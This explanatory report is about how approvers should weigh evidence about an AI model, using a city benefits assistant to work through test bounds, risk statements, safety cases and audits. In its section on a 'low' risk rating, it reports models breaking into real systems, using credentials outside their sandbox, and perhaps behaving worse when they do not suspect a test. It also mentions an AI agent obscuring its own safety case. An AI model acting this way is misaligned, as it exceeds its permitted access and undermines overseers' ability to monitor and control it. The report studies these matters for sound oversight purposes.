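| Not covered | Follow-up questions; the new housing benefit |
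| Number of tests | 1,000 questions, one answer to each |
| Result | 0 serious errors |
| Upper bound (95%) | 0.3% overall; 7.2% for the 40 questions in Portuguese |
| Scoring | Two benefits officers, who caught all 50 planted errors |
| Conditions | Copy of the live system, without access to last year's replies |
| Testers | City staff; the supplier did not see the questions beforehand |
| Proofs | None |
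| Valid until | Any change to the model, instructions or benefit rates |

Testers have to define a serious error before they see the results, because it is tempting afterwards to reclassify an awkward answer as minor. For the same reason, Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories and decision criteria in advance. When a harm is too rare to test for, Kaur advises developers to state that clean results from a test of any feasible size can't settle the question, and to name the other evidence they rely on. The city's record would need such a statement for leaked addresses.

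### Putting it in plain words

Few approvers will read the whole record, so somebody has to write the short version. One could write:

> Benefits officers checked the assistant's answers to 1,000 real questions from residents, in all six languages the city supports. They found no serious errors.

Every word of this is true. But 0% is the rate in the sample, and most readers will take it for the assistant's own rate. The mention of six languages suggests that the test was equally thorough in each, when it included only 40 questions in Portuguese. A fairer statement of the same facts would be:

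> Staff tested version 2.4 of the assistant on 1,000 questions picked at random from last year's. Benefits officers found no serious errors in the answers. A test of this size can't rule out a rate of up to 3 serious errors in every 1,000 answers, or about 600 a year. Only 40 of the questions were in Portuguese, so for Portuguese speakers the test can't rule out a rate of up to 7 in every 100. Staff did not test follow-up questions, the new housing benefit or any later version. If next year's questions are different, the error rate could be higher than these limits.

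The statement gives errors per year because officials tend to take too little account of a study's size. It leaves out the phrase "95% confidence", which belongs in the record, where a specialist can check it. No experiment has tested this wording on approvers, so it may have faults that only a trial would reveal.

Reporting only the verdict would be shorter but much riskier. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which sets out a protocol for evaluating AI, includes a check that found no false positives among 20 components and returned the verdict "SAFETY CONFIRMED". With so few components, the upper bound on the false-positive rate was 13.9%, and the check passed because the protocol had set a tolerance of 20% in advance. The paper explains that the result does not mean there are no false positives, but an approver who saw only the verdict would not know this.

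The drawback of the fairer statement for suppliers is that "600 a year" sounds alarming beside a rival's brochure with no such figure. Approvers can correct for this by asking every bidder for the same statement. A supplier that has tested nothing can't rule out any error rate, however high. Approvers still have to decide whether 600 possible errors are acceptable, which depends on how the errors would affect the residents concerned and how often the clerks make the same mistakes.

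## How should remaining risk be put to an approver?

To decide whether up to 600 serious errors a year are acceptable, the city's approver also needs to know whom the errors would harm, what would catch them, and who would switch the assistant off if they turned out to be more common. A residual-risk statement has to include these facts and be short enough for a busy person to finish.

### What the statement has to cover

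A statement of remaining risk should describe the harm concretely enough for the approver to picture it. "Incorrect output" could mean a wrong opening time or advice that costs a family its rent money. The statement should also say who would be harmed.

The approver needs to see the evidence alongside the highest frequency it allows. "No known incidents", for example, means little without an account of the search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. A fourth case turned up among transcripts the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

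Each safeguard needs a note on how someone checked that it works and is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. A list of the company's safeguards from that period would probably still have included the filters.

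The statement should then set out what remains unknown, who will monitor the system, what result would lead to withdrawal, who accepts the risk and when that acceptance expires. The trigger for withdrawal, like the definition of a serious error, is best set before staff come to depend on the system.

For the city's assistant, the statement might read as follows. The details of the safeguards and monitoring are invented.

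> The assistant will sometimes give an answer that costs residents money they are entitled to, or leads them to claim money they must later repay. People on low incomes would suffer most. From our test of 1,000 of last year's questions, we can't rule out a serious error rate as high as 3 in every 1,000 answers, or about 600 errors a year. Nearly all of these could affect Portuguese speakers, for whom the rate could be as high as 72 in every 1,000. The assistant passed questions about the new housing benefit to an officer in all 300 trials, but could still fail to do this up to 10 times in every 1,000. Residents can ask an officer to check any answer, but we don't know how many will. An engineer from outside the project confirmed that the assistant has no access to home addresses. We have not tested follow-up questions, and we don't know how often our clerks make serious errors. The benefits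 manager will have officers check 250 randomly chosen answers a month. If they find three serious errors in a month, the manager will switch the assistant off that day, and clerks will take over. The director of benefits accepts this risk on the city's behalf until 30 September, or until anyone changes the model, its instructions or the benefit rates, if that happens sooner.

The trigger of three errors is a compromise between catching problems early and avoiding false alarms. If the true rate of serious errors were 0.3%, 250 answers would contain 0.75 on average, and three or more would turn up in about 4% of months, or one false alarm roughly every two years. If the true rate were 1%, the officers would find three or more in about 46% of months, with an 84% chance of doing so at least once within three months. A trigger of one error would catch problems sooner, but would shut down an assistant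 with a 0.3% error rate in more than half of all months.

### "Unlikely" and other words

The statement of remaining risk does not use words such as "unlikely", because readers interpret them differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one person who takes "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%.

The best-known experiments concern the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines each of its probability terms as a range, so that "likely" means at least 66%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested these terms on lay people in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* describes how participants read eight sentences from an IPCC report and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each was meant to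 convey. The estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so people read "very likely" as less likely than it was meant to be, and "very unlikely" as more likely.

Defining probability words in a separate table doesn't help much. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that giving readers the IPCC's conversion table only slightly improved the match between their interpretations and the IPCC's definitions. *Verbal probabilities*, a later experiment with 924 people, used the US intelligence agencies' scale. Readers' interpretations agreed with the scale 66% of the time when the numerical range followed the word in brackets, and 32% of the time when they had no guidance. Putting the range in a separate window or a pop-up made little difference.

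The scales also differ from one another. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the IPCC and 60–90% for NATO. The bigger difficulty for approvers is at the bottom of the scale, because most arguments about whether to approve a system are about probabilities below 10%. The IPCC's "very unlikely" covers that whole range, so it applies equally to a 5% chance of a serious error and a one-in-a-million chance.

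Some organisations prefer to describe remaining risk in words because a number can look more precise than the evidence behind it. A limit such as "up to 3 in 1,000" largely avoids this problem because it gives an upper bound rather than an estimate of the true rate.

### Counts and percentages

Writing "3 in every 1,000" instead of "0.3%" can change a decision too. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient. Of those who read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing a violent act, 21% refused to discharge the patient. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit one, 41% refused. The count seems to have made clinicians picture violent people. These participants were more like approvers than most study participants are,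 because they were professionals deciding on other people's safety.

The experiment doesn't show which format led to better decisions, so the sensible precaution is to describe benefits and harms in the same format. A paper that gives correct answers as "99.7%" and errors as "600 residents" emphasises the errors, and one that does the reverse plays them down.

Readers can also pay too much attention to the first number in a count. Yamagishi (1997), in *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous than 24.14%*, found that people rated a disease that killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 as riskier than one that killed 24.14 out of 100. The city's statement therefore gives all its limits per 1,000.

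Counts have a clearer advantage when the reader has to combine several figures. Natural frequencies, which are counts that follow one group of cases through each step, make the calculation easier. Suppose the city adds software that flags 90% of serious errors but also flags 5% of good answers. At the limit of 3 in 1,000, there are 30 serious errors in 10,000 answers, and the software flags 27 of them. It also flags about 499 of the 9,970 good answers. Only 27 of the 526 flagged answers, or about one in 20, contain a serious error, though many people given only the percentages would conclude that a flagged answer is probably wrong.

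Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, gave 48 doctors diagnostic problems. The doctors reached the right answer 10% of the time with probabilities and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined two decades of such experiments in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* and found lower success rates, of 4% and 24%. Natural frequencies therefore help, but most people still get the answer wrong, so a risk statement should give the final figure as well as the steps.

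### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A supplier who worries that a statement full of limits will put approvers off may find some reassurance in research on official figures. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website and a preregistered replication. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words instead of a numerical range. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) later tested people in several countries and again found that a range did little damage to trust.

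People respond differently to different kinds of uncertainty. In *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (2020), Gustafson and Rice found that error ranges usually had no effect or a positive one, while reports of disagreement among experts tended to reduce belief in the findings. An approver who hears that the supplier's engineers and the city's officers disagree about the assistant may therefore react more strongly than one who reads an upper bound.

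These experiments mostly involved members of the public reading facts on topics such as unemployment, from sources with no product to sell. A supplier starts with less trust. Trust should also fall somewhat when the evidence is weak, and a statement that prevented this would be misleading.

### Who has to accept the risk

Several fields have formal rules for accepting a risk. MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, requires somebody with the proper authority to accept each known risk before people are exposed to it. Engineers rate the hazard's severity and probability, then look up the risk level in a matrix. The probabilities below come from the standard's example scale and refer to the life of one item.

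| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

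A programme manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to a more senior programme executive, and high risks go to the official in charge of all buying for that part of the armed forces. A representative of the system's users must agree in writing before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The city could copy this rule by asking a residents' group for written agreement.

Louis Anthony Cox made the main criticism of such matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that they sometimes rank the smaller risk higher. This can happen in the matrix above, where losses of $10 million or more count as catastrophic and losses of $1 million to $10 million as critical. A 2-in-a-million chance of losing $11 million is rated serious, with an expected loss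 of $22, while a 9-in-10,000 chance of losing $9 million is rated medium, with an expected loss of $8,100.

The usual reply is that people use a matrix only to sort hazards roughly and decide how senior the person accepting them must be, which is useful when nobody has exact figures. Few real hazards fall so close to the edges, and engineers can still calculate expected losses when they have the data. This is reasonable as long as nobody uses the colours to set budgets or add up risks, but it doesn't help when the unit is unclear. The assistant's errors would be "occasional" at 0.3% per answer, but over a year they could happen more than once a day, which sounds "frequent".

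The standard warns that the probability of a software failure is hard to determine and that past data can't establish it. For software, engineers combine the severity of the hazard with how much control the software has, and the result determines how thoroughly they must check the software.

In US federal agencies, a senior official called the authorising official formally takes responsibility for running an information system at an acceptable level of risk. Under the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework, this person receives the security plan, the assessors' findings and a list of unfixed weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official can refuse, or approve with conditions and an end date, though continuous monitoring can replace the end date. A deputy can do most of the preparation but can't sign the decision.

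British safety law also requires employers to consider what else they could do about a risk. They must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Since a Court of Appeal ruling in 1949, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The law covers health and safety, not benefit errors, but the city could use the same test.

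Suppose bilingual officers could answer all 8,000 Portuguese questions for £32,000 a year, and that a serious error costs a resident £300 on average. The officers would prevent losses of about £173,000 if the assistant's error rate is at the 7.2% limit, but only £2,400 if it is 0.1%, in which case their cost would look disproportionate. Testing another 1,000 Portuguese questions might cost £5,000, so the city should run that test before choosing and let the officers answer until the results are in.

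### A "low" risk rating

Suppose a supplier offers the city an assistant built on Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. A board member looks up the model and finds Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), which reports that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It also reports that, in tests, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, in 3.1% of scenarios.

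The board member can conclude that the model is much less prone to this than Mythos 5, which did it in 39% of scenarios, but not that it is clearly better than Opus 5.5, which did it in 3.3%. With about 1,800 scenarios, the margin of error on each figure is roughly 0.8 percentage points, or more if many scenarios are similar. The model sometimes takes things from outside, so a sandbox shouldn't be the only safeguard.

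The 3.1% doesn't show how often this would happen in the city, because Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Multiplying 3.1% by 200,000 questions to get 6,200 would therefore be meaningless. The rate in the city could also be higher than 3.1%, because the model often suspected a test and might behave worse when it didn't.

Such a figure also depends on what testers count. In Siren, a similar Anthropic test, recent models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of scenarios (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, 2026). They misused what they found there in only 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026).

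"Low" is harder to interpret than the percentage. It rests on an argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers catastrophic harm, such as a model sabotaging safety research or tampering with a government's decisions, but not wrong answers about child support. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an essay on the report, explains that Anthropic breaks the risk into factors, including the expected harm and the chance that nobody stops it, and multiplies them together. Anthropic rates these factors in words such as "low" and "somewhat low". Two "low" probabilities multiply to one in 100 if "low" means one in ten, but to one in a million if it means one in 1,000.

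The essay also points out that much of the argument treats the lack of evidence of hidden misbehaviour as a sign that there is none. That inference holds only if models are bad at hiding misbehaviour. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 better at acting covertly than earlier models, but not by enough to overturn the argument. thezvi tentatively agrees with the rating, but worries that presenting each new model as a small change from the last could keep the argument in use after it has stopped being convincing.

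The wording has changed during the year. In February, Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible". It raised the rating to "low" in August, citing the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In June, Anthropic had also corrected the summary of its document on Mythos 5, which had mistakenly given the risk as "low" instead of "very low". Someone who read only the summary could not have noticed the mistake, because either rating would have seemed plausible.

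*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside check of the August argument, relied only on Anthropic's own report. For the city, the most useful part of Anthropic's report may be its list of ways the rating could be wrong, one of which is that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The board member can ask the supplier whether the assistant might also recognise tests more often than the supplier believes, and what the supplier did to find out.

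## Does a safety case help a non-specialist decide?

The city's risk statement lists the possible harms and the gaps in the evidence, but leaves the approver to work out whether the assistant is safe enough overall. A safety case gives a conclusion on that question and each step that leads to it, so a reader can look for the weakest step. It is uncertain whether non-specialists can do this in practice, because researchers have mostly studied the engineers who write and review safety cases.

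### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, and evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test report. Lee and colleagues define an argument as the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. People writing a safety case start with one claim about the whole system and divide it into narrower claims until they can support each with evidence.

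For the city, the top claim might be that version 2.4 of the assistant is safe enough to answer residents' benefits questions until 30 September. Someone first has to define "safe enough". Suppose the director of benefits sets a limit of 3 serious errors per 1,000 answers and requires a way to stop the assistant if it exceeds that limit. Three smaller claims could then support the top one.

| Claim | Evidence |
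|---|---|
| On the subjects tested, the assistant makes at most 3 serious errors in 1,000 answers | No serious errors in 1,000 of last year's questions |
| It passes questions about the new housing benefit to an officer | It did so in all 300 trials |
| If errors become much more common, the city will notice and switch it off | Officers will check 250 answers a month; at an error rate of 1%, they have an 84% chance of reaching the trigger within three months |

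The argument is that residents will ask only about subjects in the test or about the new benefit, so the first two claims together cover every answer. The third limits the harm if one of them is wrong.

A defeater is a specific doubt that would invalidate a step in the case if it were true. One defeater here is that residents will ask follow-up questions, which the test left out. If the assistant does worse on those, the first claim may be false even though the test report is accurate. The city could test follow-up questions, send them to an officer, or narrow the claim to first answers. It could also state that the doubt is unresolved, so the approver at least knows that part of the first claim is a guess.

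### From nuclear reactors to AI models

According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators had begun to set goals instead of prescribing methods, so each operator had to show how its design met the goals. The railways adopted safety cases after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash, offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. In defence, the best-known definition comes from a British military standard, which ties every case to a specific use in a specific environment. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 pointed out that safety cases can degenerate into paperwork.

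Engineers who write a safety case for aircraft software have a detailed specification to check it against, and the software doesn't change after certification. Lee and colleagues explain that AI systems are different because developers train a large model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. So nobody has a complete specification of its behaviour, and new abilities can appear when someone gives it different instructions or tools. Updates can change its behaviour again after approval. An AI safety case therefore needs to include the conditions under which each claim holds and the changes that would require it to be reassessed.

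Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and used them to design templates for safety cases. They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types, and offer patterns for four recurring problems: discovering a system's abilities through testing, judging answers when nobody knows the right one, handling frequent updates, and deciding by thresholds. For instance, a case can argue that a new system is no worse than the present one. The city would have to count its clerks' errors before it could use this pattern. Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a government system that evaluates tenders.

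A template could help an approver notice an empty box, just as city officials could notice a missing accuracy figure without knowing any statistics. A template also makes a weak case easier to write, because the writer can fill every box without thinking hard about any. The review covers how people construct safety cases, so it can't show which effect is larger for readers.

### Searching for what could be wrong

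People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they are prone to confirmation bias, interpreting information in favour of what they already believe. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter kind of case that includes a record of the search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. It distinguishes evidence that is too weak to support a claim from evidence that contradicts it. The missing follow-up questions weaken the city's evidence, whereas an officer who caught the assistant telling a widow that she had no entitlement would have evidence against the claim.

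In one example, an analyst reads a test report and writes that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually do that if nobody counts its failures, so the analyst changes the claim to N tests in a row without a failure, and no other failures. A non-specialist could raise that objection and all the doubts that remain, such as whether the testers could recognise a failure and whether they tested the software that will go into use.

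Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to consider how well the evidence e distinguishes a true claim c from a false one. A popular measure is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] ÷ [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for evidence that is equally likely either way, and negative for evidence against the claim. The city's clean test result has a probability of 37% if the assistant's error rate is 0.1%, and of almost nothing if the rate is 1%. As evidence for the lower rate over the higher, it scores nearly 1. As evidence for 0.05% over 0.1%, it scores only about 0.25. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend working out exact values, and think that a rough judgement of low, medium or high is useful enough.

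Authors also have to state their confidence. If the top claim follows from the smaller ones, and these are independent, then confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each. Three claims at 95% give

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

and 20 claims at 95% give only about 0.36. An approver who reads that the authors have high confidence in every part of a long case should therefore not assume that they have high confidence in the whole. Somebody still has to estimate the 95%, and more elaborate calculations have a poor record. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods of calculating confidence in a safety case and, by altering the inventors' own examples, got implausible results from all of them.

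An approver can often gain confidence by accepting a weaker claim. If the test resembles real use, the city's 1,000 answers give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.3%, and more than 99.9% confidence that it is below 1%.

A separate team can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is not safe enough. A counter-case needs only one strong defeater to succeed. In the city, it could be that the test can't rule out 72 serious errors in every 1,000 answers to Portuguese speakers, when the director's limit is 3. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that a completely independent team may raise irrelevant doubts, and they left the usefulness of counter-cases to later evaluation. A non-specialist may find two opposing cases easier to judge than one, because each side has a reason to point out what the other has left out.

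Habli and colleagues wrote the BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded, for managers, lawyers and policymakers as well as safety specialists. It combines an argument about ethics with arguments about the whole system and any purpose-built or general-purpose models inside it. In the city, the system argument would cover the clerks and the monthly checks, and the ethics argument would cover who bears the remaining risk. The director needs no knowledge of AI to decide whether it is fair for Portuguese speakers to bear most of that risk. But the decision depends on the figure of 72 in 1,000 being right, and the director has to take that figure on trust from the technical argument.

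### How people read safety cases

Specialists appear to gain confidence more through discussion than through calculation. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* An assurance case makes the same kind of argument as a safety case, but for any important property, such as security. The practitioners' methods included peer review, searching for defeaters and working through checklists. The interviews also covered confirmation bias and doubts about numerical confidence scores. The practitioners' accounts of what makes them confident don't show that their confidence was justified, but a non-specialist can at least ask whether anyone used these methods and what they found.

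Length is a serious obstacle even for experts. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). Yu and colleagues cite Tim Kelly's warning that reviewers may have to work so hard to find the argument that they end up checking the presentation instead. Safety case writers make this worse when they assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do. Yu and colleagues also had four AI models review safety cases. The models found some real flaws, but they also invented some and made comments too general to be useful. The best were DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, which are now well behind the leading models, so the experiment is weak evidence of what AI reviewers can do today.

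Finished safety cases can contain errors of reasoning. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, examined three industrial safety cases and found a significant number of logical fallacies, with common themes. Three cases are too few to estimate how common such errors are across industry. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that writing a case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Approvers therefore can't assume that a case is sound just because competent people wrote it.

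Many authors draw their safety cases as diagrams, with boxes for claims and lines to the evidence. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) reports that the main benefit for adopters of the leading notation is better understanding among the people on a project. This is testimony from organisations that had already chosen the notation, and experiments on similar diagrams are less encouraging. Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, compared graphical and written risk notes on diagrams of security threats. Participants understood both equally well, but spent 23% less time per task with the graphical ones.

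The reader's training may matter more than the format. In experiments, university students with and without formal training both learned about business processes from a written description, but only those with training learned significantly from a diagram. If safety cases are similar, a board should receive the argument in prose, with the diagram as an appendix. Graydon warns in *Formal Assurance Arguments* that expressing a case in formal logic could exclude even more readers.

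No known experiment has tested whether a safety case in any format helps non-specialist approvers make better decisions. The evidence is poor for engineers too. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in this field, reports little serious research into whether safety cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money would. Much of what exists comes from interviews and accounts of successful projects. The paper notes that the lack of research doesn't show that safety cases are ineffective, since few companies share their cases and none would pay to do the same safety work twice for a comparison.

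They also suggest that safety cases might work by making the engineers who write them understand their system better. If so, those engineers get much of the benefit, and an approver who only reads the finished document gets less. A company that automates the writing could lose that benefit altogether.

### When a document no longer proves understanding

In a talk called *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) separates the struggle that helps people understand a system from the struggle of handling long, complicated documents. AI could usefully remove the second but might also remove the first. He had Google's Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a formal language and back, and it changed or lost some of the meaning in 36 of them (about 13%). For example, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" came back as just "complexities".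 Current models would probably do better, but a reader would still have to understand the original to notice the remaining mistakes.

Bloomfield also asked ChatGPT and Gemini to find defeaters in the same project report, and used the overlap to estimate how many they had missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by tagging one catch and counting the tags in the next. If two searchers find n₁ and n₂ defeaters, of which m are the same, then the estimated total is

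N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose a benefits officer lists 12 doubts about the assistant and an outsider lists 10, with 6 in common. The estimated total is 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6), and they have found 16 between them, so about four are probably still missing. Bloomfield calls his own estimate, which used doubts found by AI models, speculative, partly because the models share training material and are likely to overlook the same things. They missed the doubt he considered most important, though they found its general type. He also warns that such tools can displace people's own thinking.

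Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to show separately that they understand the system, because a polished safety case no longer proves that anyone does. They add that pressure to decide quickly leaves less time for scrutiny, and that an AI agent inside an organisation could interfere with its own safety case, for example by making it too complicated for the decision-maker to follow.

Their idea of understanding comes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, whose ideas Bloomfield applied to safety cases in *Understanding* (2026). For Elgin, understanding a body of information means grasping how it fits together well enough to reason from it and act on it, even if some of it isn't literally true. An underground railway map distorts distances, but passengers can still use it to reach the right station. Elgin calls such useful simplifications "felicitous falsehoods". The city's safety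 case relies on one when it assumes that next year's questions will be like last year's. The approver needs to know about this assumption, and that a new benefit or a change in the law could make it too inaccurate to use.

Barrett and colleagues list four things that a decision-maker has to understand.

| Object of understanding | For the city's director |
|---|---|
| Safety justification | Why the tests and safeguards support the top claim |
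| System in context | How the assistant, its supplier, the officers and the residents affect one another |
| Decision | What the approval allows, and who suffers if it is wrong |
| Choice of decision | Why the city is considering an assistant instead of more clerks or clearer forms |

The choice of decision limits the value of the other three, because someone can understand them perfectly and still answer the wrong question.

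The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, which is a small safety case. Its top claim is that the person understands the material well enough to make this decision. Four smaller claims cover the four objects, and the person supports each by showing five capabilities. The questions below are invented for the city.

| Capability | Question for the director | A good answer |
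|---|---|---|
| Reason | Why check answers every month if the test found no serious errors? | The test allows up to 3 in 1,000 and left out follow-up questions |
| Explain | What would you tell a residents' group? | A plain account that they can repeat correctly |
| Predict | The supplier changes the model in June. What follows? | The test result no longer applies and the approval lapses |
| Challenge | What has the case overlooked? | Residents may never discover that an answer was wrong, so they won't ask an officer to check it |
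| Revise | The assistant gets one follow-up question in 50 seriously wrong. What now? | Send follow-up questions to officers, or withdraw approval |

The decision-maker doesn't have to show all of this for every detail. Under warranted deference, the director could leave the statistics to an independent analyst, but would have to know how the safety case uses the upper bound and give a reason for trusting the analyst. The director's list of what they don't understand could include the inner workings of the underlying model, but not the reason for the limit of 3 errors in 1,000.

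### What the trial showed

Four people with backgrounds including safety engineering and philosophy tried the method over 12 weeks, with help from a team leader and the method's developer. In the main scenario, the head of a fictional robotics company wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work beside people. The team played both the experts who write the safety case and the person who decides.

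The company had planned to let staff use the model for general purposes, but the team's analysis could not justify this, partly because the safety case Google DeepMind had published for its own internal use did not carry over to a customer. The team narrowed the plan to software development and added controls. Finally, instead of asking whether to deploy, it asked the safer question of whether to pay for more controls and evidence. This change of question may be the method's most useful feature for an approver, since people who receive a finished case often feel they can only say yes or no.

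The list of gaps also exposed a weakness in the case. Its top claim included a target probability of 1 in 10,000, and one participant, acting as decision-maker, admitted to not knowing where this number came from, although the decision depended on it. The team's own list of defeaters records that nobody had derived the number.

Another participant thought the case seemed suspiciously complete, and warned that a good argument can make people feel they understand something before they do, as may have happened to the robo-adviser's customers. Barrett and colleagues treat such unease as a reason to search for further defeaters.

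The second scenario concerned the argument in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligent AI with current techniques would cause a catastrophe. The decision-makers would be heads of government considering a treaty. The team could still identify the four objects, but more of the evidence consisted of theories and analogies because no such system exists yet. The team only sketched this case, and doubted that anyone could dismiss all the serious defeaters.

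The trial is weak evidence that the method would work for real approvers. The participants had helped build the case and knew far more about it than a board member would. Each took only one of the four objects, so nobody had to show that they understood the whole. The team designed tests of understanding for the robotics scenario but did not give them to decision-makers.

### Could a busy approver pass?

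One objection is that approvers can't master this material. A minister or hospital chief executive has perhaps an hour for a decision, and the team designed 33 tests for the robotics scenario alone. One of those tests allows 90 minutes for finding new defeaters without AI assistance. Approvers can reduce the work by deferring to others. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who defers to a technology chief, who defers to a head of research, who defers to safety engineers, but they leave open how the chief executive could show that such a chain is trustworthy. If the only grounds are job titles and a good reputation, the approver again relies on the cues that the method was supposed to improve on.

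The reply is that approvers need to understand only the few points in the safety case that their decision depends on, and that somebody can test them on those. The tests from the trial make this fairly convincing. In one, the decision-maker writes a page for a production-line worker, and passes if the worker can then answer basic questions correctly and an expert finds nothing misleading. In another, an expert prepares six possible changes in secret, such as halving the number of human reviewers, and the decision-maker has to predict the effects of at least five. In a third, the decision-maker has to find all of the two or three errors planted in a description of the system. Finding errors in a technical document may be too hard for most approvers, but predicting what happens after a model update mostly takes a clear explanation and some thought.

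Unlike reading another summary, testing also makes it harder for approvers to mistake familiarity for understanding. Its effects may also last. American education officials who read how a study worked still gave its result more weight six weeks later than officials who had seen only the number. That evidence concerns beliefs about schools, so it is only suggestive here.

The reply is weaker on who sets the questions. Choosing questions that test the important points requires expertise that the approver lacks, and an expert who wants the system approved could choose easy ones. Under the trial's plans, the people who wrote the case would mark many of the answers, and decision-makers would mark some of their own. Staff may also hesitate to tell a minister that he or she has failed. The test should therefore be set and marked by someone who is outside the project and doesn't report to the approver.

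The reply seems right for a short test and a short case, but not for a 500-page case and the full set of tests, where the objection seems right. The city could give its director a one-page case that lists the open defeaters, then check the director's understanding with three prediction questions and one planted error. A director who answered wrongly or missed the error could ask for another explanation, hand the decision to someone better placed to make it, or postpone it.

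Passing such a test may not lead to better decisions, but researchers could find out fairly cheaply. They could give approvers a mix of sound and flawed cases, test half of the approvers on the main points before they decide, and see whether that half approves fewer flawed cases without rejecting more sound ones.

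## How much weight should an outside audit or review carry?

An approver who can't follow part of a safety case has to rely on somebody who can, often an outside auditor or reviewer. But the word "audited" can refer to very different amounts of checking. Some auditors test the AI system itself, while others only read the company's policies.

### Who audits, and what they examine

Internal auditors know the company's systems and can usually see more than an outsider, but they work for the same company as the people they check. A contracted auditor is an outsider hired by the company, which often has a say in what the auditor examines. A fully independent auditor doesn't depend on the company for the appointment, the fee or permission to report. It also matters whom the auditor is independent of. If the city hires a firm to test its benefits assistant, that firm is independent of the supplier,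 but not of city managers who have already announced a launch date.

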